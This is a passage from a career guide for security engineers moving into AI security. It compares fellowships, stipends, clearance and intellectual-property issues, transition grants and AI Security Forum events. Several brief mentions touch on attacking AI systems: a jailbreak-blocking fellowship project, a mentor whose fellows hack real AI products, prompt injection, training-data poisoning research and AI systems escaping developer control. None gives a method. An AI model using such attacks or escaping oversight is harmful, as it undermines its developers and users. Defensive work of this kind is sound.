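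By May, Anthropic had dropped that passage, but it still looked for people who had tested systems by breaking into them, reported software flaws or won bug bounties. The projects it advertises involve similar work. In one, fellows built AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of exploitable flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Another fellow's project was closer to protecting Anthropic's own models, though from misuse by customers rather than from theft. According to Anthropic, it produced a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks using only a few examples, and the company used the work in its ASL-3 safeguards.

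The format favors projects of this kind. Fellows work mainly with open models and public interfaces, and they are supposed to publish. Anyone can look for flaws in public code with a public model, but much of the work of protecting weights happens inside systems that a company shouldn't show to someone visiting for four months or let them describe in a paper.

Keri Warr's two roles illustrate the difference. Warr is technical lead of Anthropic's infrastructure security engineering team and one of five possible mentors for its security fellows. Warr also mentors at MATS. MATS's *Keri Warr* describes a stream (a group of projects under one mentor) on reaching SL4 and SL5, with subjects including confidential computing, cluster security, supply chains and preventing the theft of model weights. Someone who wants to work on these with Warr can apply for that stream by name. At Anthropic, they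 would go through a matching process and might be assigned another mentor and a project on finding software flaws.

The MATS track focuses on protecting the machines and weights behind advanced AI, which MATS's *Systems Security* explicitly distinguishes from work on jailbreaks. In one stream, fellows look for ways information can leak through GPUs, network switches, power supplies and chillers. They write a hypothesis and a test plan before they start, and their mentor encourages them to abandon failing ideas quickly and switch to a fallback project. A side-channel specialist could begin this work almost immediately. The stream described in MATS's *Lucid Computing* would suit someone from confidential computing, because its fellows work on clusters that can prove where and how a job ran.

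The SL5 stream probably brings fellows closest to the conditions inside a secure frontier developer. MATS's *Guy*, a profile of one of the mentors, describes mock SL5 data centres that the SL5 team is prototyping in coordination with frontier developers. Fellows may get to attend company meetings and work in the team's offices at least one day a week. The stream is for strong engineers who want to lead projects or organisations, so it should appeal to mid-career professionals more than another junior research post would. Guy's background is in low-level engineering for supercomputer hardware and research on flaws in embedded devices.

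Applicants still have to read each stream's description, because not every stream on the track is about protecting model weights. One mentor wants fellows to hack real AI products to push companies to invest in better alignment techniques, which is useful but different work.

ERA's residency leans towards hardware and verification. Its listed research managers include a robotics engineer who has worked on embedded systems, a researcher who builds tools for checking whether data centres comply with future AI agreements, and a RAND researcher who studies how to secure valuable algorithms. A firmware engineer could fit in well, though some of the projects would be more useful to governments that want to inspect developers than to the developers. Heron's project areas are mixed, so what a fellow learns there depends on the project they pick.

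Machine learning requirements differ even within one programme. Machine learning expertise is preferred but not required for the MATS track, whose successful applicants have come from technology companies' security teams, chip design, government security work and hacking competitions. Warr asks for "non-zero experience" in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, and prefers depth in two of them. A security engineer who has trained and served a small model on a rented accelerator could reasonably claim the machine learning experience.

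### What fellows went on to do

More than 200 people have been Anthropic fellows since early 2025. Anthropic says that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full time to work on AI safety, and that over 65% published work from the fellowship. According to the May advert, 25 to 50% of fellows got an offer, depending on the cohort. MATS has 631 alumni, and 75% of those who graduated before 2026 now work in AI safety or security.

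These are good results, but they cover fellows in every subject, so a security engineer can't tell from them how the security fellows did. Many of the other fellows were machine learning researchers with different options.

They also have no comparison group. Suppose 35 of 100 fellows join the company, and 25 of those 35 could have got a job there anyway. The fellowship then changed the outcome for only ten people. Because the programmes choose people who look likely to succeed, some fellows could almost certainly have got these jobs without the fellowship. That share is probably larger among experienced security staff, who can already apply for jobs that don't require machine learning. A fairer test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

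I would put more weight on where a particular mentor's previous fellows work now, a smaller question that an applicant can investigate.

 

### Mortgages, clearances and employers' claims

Anthropic's stipend is about $67,000 for four months, equivalent to $200,000 a year. That is less than its permanent security jobs pay, but enough to cover most mortgages. MATS pays $19,200 for the whole programme, so an engineer whose household costs $9,000 a month would be $7,800 short by the end, before tax. Free housing in Berkeley doesn't help much with a mortgage elsewhere unless the engineer can rent out the house.

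The greater risk is being out of work after the fellowship. Half to three-quarters of the fellows in Anthropic's previous cohorts didn't get an offer from the company. If the same engineer then took four months to find a job, they would use another $36,000 of savings. Unpaid leave from their current employer would remove most of this risk, so it is worth asking for before resigning. Heron's part-time format avoids the problem because fellows can keep their jobs, but at its maximum of 30 hours a week, a fellow with a 40-hour job would be working 70 hours.

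People who hold a security clearance often need approval for outside work, have to report continuing foreign contacts, and must submit related writing for review before they publish it. A fellowship with a remote team in several countries and a paper due in three months could trigger all three requirements. Someone who leaves a cleared job also loses the agency sponsorship that keeps the clearance active. They should ask their security officer how easily they could regain the clearance, since it may be one reason an AI developer would hire them.

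Cleared staff may also have little public work to show. The MATS Residency, a separate and longer programme, lets applicants whose strongest work is confidential have two referees vouch for their contribution, although it still asks for one work sample. The residency lasts 6 to 24 months, takes up to 30 people a year and has offices in Washington, Berkeley and London. The next application window opens in March 2027. But MATS wants experienced researchers with a substantial body of work, and weight protection isn't among the areas it is most excited about. A cleared analyst who has mostly run networks would have a harder time getting in than one who has led original technical research.

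Intellectual-property clauses matter most for Heron's fellows, because they keep their jobs while they do the research. Many employment contracts in technology give the employer any invention related to its business. California protects work that employees do in their own time with their own equipment, except for inventions that relate to the employer's business or planned research. An engineer at a cloud security company who builds an open-source tool for securing clusters could easily fall under that exception. Heron also asks applicants whether they can legally work as contractors, and some employers forbid outside contracts. The engineer should get written permission that names the project and allows publication. Resigning first avoids most of these problems, but taking leave doesn't, because the contract usually stays in force.

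### Applying directly or trying a project first

80,000 Hours advises that most security jobs at AI companies require little or no knowledge of AI at the start, which is a reason to skip fellowships. If a developer would hire an engineer now to run access management or investigate intrusions, a fellowship only delays the move. Someone who applies to MATS on December 17 and is accepted will finish on August 20, eight months later. They could have spent part of that time in a permanent job, working on real clusters that fellows are unlikely to see.

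Needing a visa can also be a reason to apply directly for a permanent job. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, but it does for many permanent employees. An engineer in India without the right to work in the US, UK or Canada therefore can't become an Anthropic fellow but could still be hired. MATS and ERA, however, offer visa support.

The argument for a trial project is that engineers can learn whether they like the work and are good at it, which they can't learn from applying directly for a job. A Heron project takes eight hours a week, so they can find out before leaving a senior job they might regret giving up. A fellowship also lets a mentor watch someone solve problems for months, which is better evidence of ability than an interview. When the mentor leads a security team at a frontier developer, as Warr does, that evidence reaches the people who make hiring decisions.

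Engineers seeking work close to what they already do gain little from a paper on AI security and should apply directly first. Most of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adverts in the sample of 16 are for this kind of work. A fellowship is worth more to someone who wants to move into research, such as a penetration tester who wants to build AI agents or a chip engineer who wants to work on verification. It also makes sense for someone AI developers have already turned down for lack of relevant work.

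An engineer can apply for jobs while a fellowship application is under review, and MATS doesn't count earlier rejections against people who reapply. MATS also offers an extension, which suits fellows who want to work on problems that few employers are hiring for yet. After the first 12 weeks, fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of those who apply are accepted.

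## Career grants, advising and community events

Fellowships suit security professionals who want to spend months on a research project. Others only need living expenses while they study, or an introduction to someone who is hiring. Much of this help comes from a community that was interested in security careers before AI developers were hiring many security staff.

### The 2019 argument for security careers

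Zabel and Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In 2019 they wrote a post on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. They argued that people who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics or AI disasters, should consider information security. They feared that a state would steal advanced AI. The state might use it carelessly, or the theft might speed up the race to build AI and leave too little time for safety research.

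Open Philanthropy had also been trying without success since February 2018 to hire a full-time security expert to help the organisations it funded. Good candidates could earn six or seven figures leading large teams elsewhere, and a job at a grantmaker would do less for their careers.

Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated demand for about 3 to 15 security experts in jobs focused on catastrophic risk. They thought it more likely than not that the number would pass 25 within ten years, and at least "plausible" that it would pass 75. The forecast of 25 seems to have come true early, since Chaver's count is already equivalent to 40 to 60 full-time workers. Whether the number has passed 75 depends on how one counts part-time contributors. Most of the growth is recent. In 2022, when Anthropic's security team was still two part-timers, only a few other people were working on the problem, according to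 *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*.

The post's tentative advice was to train in a top industry team, such as Google's, or at an agency such as the NSA. That was good advice, judging by who AI developers have hired since. But Zabel and Muehlhauser mainly hoped that people already worried about catastrophic risk would learn security, because they expected other experts to find the work unattractive. 80,000 Hours now puts more weight on experienced security staff learning about AI. Pay and prestige are much less of a problem at a frontier developer than they were at a small grantmaker in 2019.

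### Grants for time off work

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* describes grants for people at any career stage, in any country, who want careers that could reduce global catastrophic risk. The grants can cover degrees, certifications, online courses, unpaid internships, independent study and career exploration. One listed example is a software engineer who spends three months studying for information security certifications. None of the examples is a security engineer learning about AI, but Chaver, who works at Coefficient Giving, recommends the grants to security specialists who don't yet have a job or project in mind.

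The application consists of a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, half a page of budget, a two-page CV, any university transcripts and a few questions. Some applicants also have a brief video interview. Coefficient Giving aims to decide within six weeks and can sometimes decide faster. An engineer with a month's notice period should therefore apply at least ten weeks before the break, and shouldn't resign until the money is certain. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving began assessing applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses and its own transition grants, but expected this to last only several weeks.

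Coefficient Giving wants its money to make a difference, so it may turn down a promising applicant who has equivalent support elsewhere. An engineer whose employer offers paid study leave would probably have a weak case. Recipients have to report any other income they receive during the funded period, and Coefficient Giving may then change the size of the grant.

There is no standard grant size. Open Philanthropy's *Support for career development and transitions* lists a total of $6,725,013 for 2022 to 2024, or about $2.2 million a year across all subjects. If the average grant were $30,000, that would fund about 75 people a year, only some of them moving into security.

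A budget for a three-month unpaid break might look like this. All the figures are invented, for an engineer living in the United States:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Housing, at $3,000 a month | $9,000 |
| Food, transport and bills, at $1,800 a month | $5,400 |
| Health insurance, at $900 a month | $2,700 |
| Rented accelerators, 150 hours at $2 | $300 |
| Course fees and books | $600 |
| One trip to meet people in the field | $1,500 |
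| **Spending** | **$19,500** |
| Set aside for tax, at 20% of the grant | $4,875 |
| **Grant requested** | **$24,375** |

To budget for a 20% tax, the engineer has to divide the spending by 0.8. Adding 20% to the spending gives $23,400, which would leave only $18,720 after tax.

The budget also leaves out the engineer's lost pay. At a salary of $240,000, three months' pay is $60,000 before tax, and the grant would replace about 41% of that. If finding a job took a month longer than planned, living costs and tax would add another $7,125.

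Many engineers won't need to take time off to study. 80,000 Hours advises experienced people to start applying for jobs immediately, because they may get hired faster than they expect. A grant, like a fellowship, makes more sense for someone whose applications have failed for a reason that study could fix.

### Money for workshops, organisations and research

Transition grants support individual careers, but Coefficient Giving has separate funding for people who want to train others through programmes and events. This funding covers activities including courses, conferences, workshops and retreats, according to *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice from CSDE, a university research centre. According to *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk, effective altruism*, most decisions take up to three months, and projects focused on transformative AI have a separate application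 route. That route is probably the right one for a cloud engineer who wants to run a weekend course on securing GPU clusters. Chaver says Coefficient Giving would like to fund training in AI risk for security engineers, as well as forums where they can work together.

For people ready to start an organisation or a large project, she suggests a third funding source, Coefficient Giving's request for proposals on AI governance. 80,000 Hours also lists three possible backers for founders: Coefficient Giving's Navigators Incubator, Seldon Lab and Halcyon Futures.

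OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program pays for research projects, so it might suit a penetration tester who wants to build and test a defensive tool, but would be a poor match for one who wants three months to read about machine learning. The grant could help with a career move because the applicant could show the finished tool to an employer, but they have to know what to build before applying.

### Advice and part-time contributions

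Chaver and 80,000 Hours both recommend career advice from Heron, the organisation behind the part-time fellowship. Heron specialises in information security, so its advisers should be able to suggest different employers to a firmware engineer and a compliance manager. 80,000 Hours also offers calls. An engineer will get more from a call by bringing two or three job adverts and asking which requirements they don't meet. They should also ask about alternatives to Heron's own fellowship, since an adviser may think of that first.

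Specialists can contribute through the SL5 Task Force's technical working groups while keeping their jobs. The task force needs practical knowledge that AI researchers rarely have. For example, someone who has built shielded rooms for a defence contractor could judge whether the draft building rules would work in a data centre full of cooling pipes.

This route is best for people who already know something the task force needs. A specialist could read the controls in their field and send the team a specific correction or a workable design, which would show their ability better than a general offer to help. They would also meet security staff from several developers through the work. However, the work takes up evenings, and an employer may object to an employee helping to write a standard that its competitors will use.

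### The AI Security Forum and DEF CON

In 2023, a group of people worried about catastrophic risk held a half-day meeting near DEF CON, a large annual hacking conference in Las Vegas, just before it opened. According to the AI Security Forum's *X-InfoSec Forum '23*, the organisers wanted to help people find jobs and mentors and to make moving into the field less risky. One planned workshop was about building a career in information security.

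The meeting grew into the AI Security Forum, a series of one-day events:

| Place | Date | Expected size | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | August 10, 2023 | Not announced | Invitation, after registering interest |
| Las Vegas | August 8, 2024 | About 180 | Application |
| Paris | February 9, 2025 | About 150 | Interest form |
| Washington | July 9, 2025 | About 150 | Application |
| Las Vegas | August 7, 2025 | About 200 | Application |
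| Tel Aviv | December 10, 2025 | About 200 | Application |
| Washington | June 18, 2026 | Not announced | Invitation, after applying |

Places at the AI Security Forum are limited, and before the 2024 event it told people that applying early would improve their chances. Anthropic's Jason Clinton was on the programme in Las Vegas three years in a row.

Event subjects vary by city. In Washington in 2025, the AI Security Forum held workshops on hardware, model weights, and cooperation between companies and government. Its speakers included two members of Congress and Nvidia's chief security officer. The forum's Paris event, scheduled near an international AI summit, mixed talks with hands-on demonstrations.

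The Las Vegas programme is the most technical. In August 2025, the AI Security Forum had 19 sessions in four specialised tracks. Six were about securing AI infrastructure and two were about using hardware to verify what AI developers do. The other 11 covered AI as an attacker or defensive uses of AI, and the defensive track included the threat from AI agents inside a company. One speaker mapped the attack surface of a giant data centre from satellite images, amateur drone footage and utility diagrams, in a talk that a physical security specialist could follow without knowing any machine learning. By then, no session was specifically about careers, so newcomers had to find contacts over meals and at the demonstrations.

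80,000 Hours also recommends FMxAI, a conference on AI and formal methods. It suits formal verification specialists from chip making or aviation.

People who can't get an invitation can go to other events. The AI Village ran talks, posters and hacking competitions inside DEF CON from August 7 to 9, 2026. In June, academics and industry practitioners met at Stanford for a new annual conference on attacks and defences, announced in Stanford Security Lab's *The Real World AI Security conference 2026*. Both events focus more on the security of AI systems in general than on protecting the companies that build them, so they are better for learning about attacks than for meeting an AI developer's infrastructure team.

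### Why many security professionals stay away

Harriet Farlow runs Mileva Security Labs, an Australian AI security company, according to her Black Hat MEA conference biography, *Harriet Farlow*. She previously worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. In *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern* (2026), posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, she describes two groups that talk past each other.

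Farlow writes that many security professionals hear AI safety arguments as abstract philosophy, or "Terminator doom stuff". Safety researchers have told her that her work focuses too much on present-day harms and ordinary companies' systems. She thinks the two groups share many worries, including loss of control, misuse and fragile systems. A bank's security team has to deal with ransomware and leaked records this year, so its members understandably spend little time on models that don't exist yet.

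She also objects to the way safety researchers have taken up security. Most of the interest she sees is in stopping China from stealing models from OpenAI or Anthropic. She fears this will draw attention away from weaknesses, such as prompt injection, in the AI systems that millions of organisations use. Better security at the developers' offices wouldn't fix those weaknesses. She also argues that once governments treat AI as a strategic asset, they may accept more secrecy and risk to stay ahead.

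Farlow's concern about priorities is reasonable, but the two kinds of work compete less than she suggests. An expert in InfiniBand networks or tamper-resistant chips has skills that a frontier cluster needs and an insurance company's chatbot mostly doesn't. Competition is more direct for people who test models for weaknesses, because both kinds of employer want them. Farlow's account of what security professionals think rests on her own conversations, and she has a commercial interest in the gap she describes because her company trains security staff in AI.

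LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post under the site's ban on AI-written or AI-edited text, though this doesn't prove that AI wrote it. The post shows no replies, but a comment on another post, *LessWrong can and should become a hacker community*, gives some idea of how a regular reader might have answered. The commenter was "very excited" about more security experts working on AI safety, but thought that turning the forum or the field into a hacker community would involve many trade-offs. Security professionals might reasonably conclude that people in the field value their skills more than their culture.

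Some AI developers ask for a passion for AI safety in their job adverts, but a good access-management engineer can do the work without a firm view on superintelligence. Having a view matters more for a transition grant, because applicants have to explain how their career could reduce catastrophic risk.

### A small community with few funders

These routes could favour people who already belong to the community that created them. Coefficient Giving says it is particularly interested in applicants who have "deeply engaged" with questions about catastrophic risk or the long-term future. Someone who has spent years in effective altruism groups can easily show this in a personal statement, but a better engineer from a bank may never have come across the vocabulary.

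*Consider attending the AI Security Forum '24, a 1-day pre-DEFCON event* (Rogers-Smith, 2024) gives a rough breakdown of the previous year's guests. Between 30 and 40% came from AI developers and research organisations, 20 to 25% from universities, and 15 to 20% from government agencies and think tanks. Only about 15% came from other technology companies, and the breakdown has no category for banks, hospitals or manufacturers. The organisers planned to invite a similar group in 2024. If the mix stayed the same, about 27 of the 180 guests would have come from other technology companies.

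The same few people also fill several roles. Caleb Parikh helped organise all six forums in the table from 2024 onwards, and Sella Nevo of RAND was on the programme of at least five. Heron helped run the Tel Aviv event, where the AI Security Forum listed two of Heron's staff and Chaver among the speakers. A newcomer could meet a career adviser, a fellowship organiser and a grantmaker at one event. But if those people shared a blind spot or disliked a newcomer, that person would have few other places to go for help.

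The Washington events have reached further, drawing a much broader group than the effective altruism movement, though still one of people with well-known employers. The AI Security Forum says the 2025 edition drew people from organisations including Nvidia, Meta, the Department of Homeland Security and the State Department. For 2026, the DC AI Security Forum's *Applications Open* asked for people from cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and defence, and listed the security companies Wiz and CrowdStrike among past participants.

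Frontier developers pay their own security staff and would keep hiring if Coefficient Giving lost interest. Dependence on a few funders is a bigger problem for independent research on AI systems that escape their developers' control, which Chaver thinks people outside the AI safety community are very unlikely to take up. Someone considering leaving a permanent job for that research should ask a prospective employer how many funders it has and how many months its money would last.

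### Whether grants and events lead to jobs

There is less evidence that career grants, advising and community events help people move into the field than there is for fellowships, which at least publish the share of fellows who found work in it. Coefficient Giving presents four past recipients of its transition grants, all of whom now work on AI or biosecurity risks. None was an experienced security professional who went on to protect a frontier developer.

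Among the grant recipients, Alexandra Souly comes closest to having moved from conventional cybersecurity into AI security. Her grant let her leave a software engineering job in cloud automation at Microsoft to take a master's degree in machine learning. She then joined the UK AI Security Institute and co-authored the 2025 study on poisoning training data. Another recipient, Bryce Cai, used his grant to take an internship that became a permanent job testing AI models' biological abilities. He estimates that his move into AI safety would have taken several months longer without the money, which is a useful benefit but suggests he would have made the move anyway.

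Coefficient Giving chose these stories to promote the grants, and readers have no list of recipients whose plans failed. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our recent effective* covers a round of about $13 million for organisations that help people into high-impact careers. It gives an average modelled social return of roughly 5,500 times the money granted, and calls the estimates early and uncertain. The model covers future benefits across many causes, so its result provides almost no evidence about whether a network engineer will find a job.

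The evidence on events is mostly anecdotal. Wim van der Schoot, who ran the first forum in 2023, was working in security engineering at Anthropic by August 2025, but organisers aren't typical attendees, and nothing shows that the event led to the job. One reader of the 2019 post commented that it had prompted them to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google, starting the next Tuesday. Someone later asked how the move had gone, but no answer appears.

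An advice call takes an hour and a forum takes a day, so either is worth trying even if the chance of a useful introduction is small. Leaving a $240,000 job for three months of study requires stronger evidence, which an engineer can get by first asking two or three hiring managers whether the planned study would change their decision.
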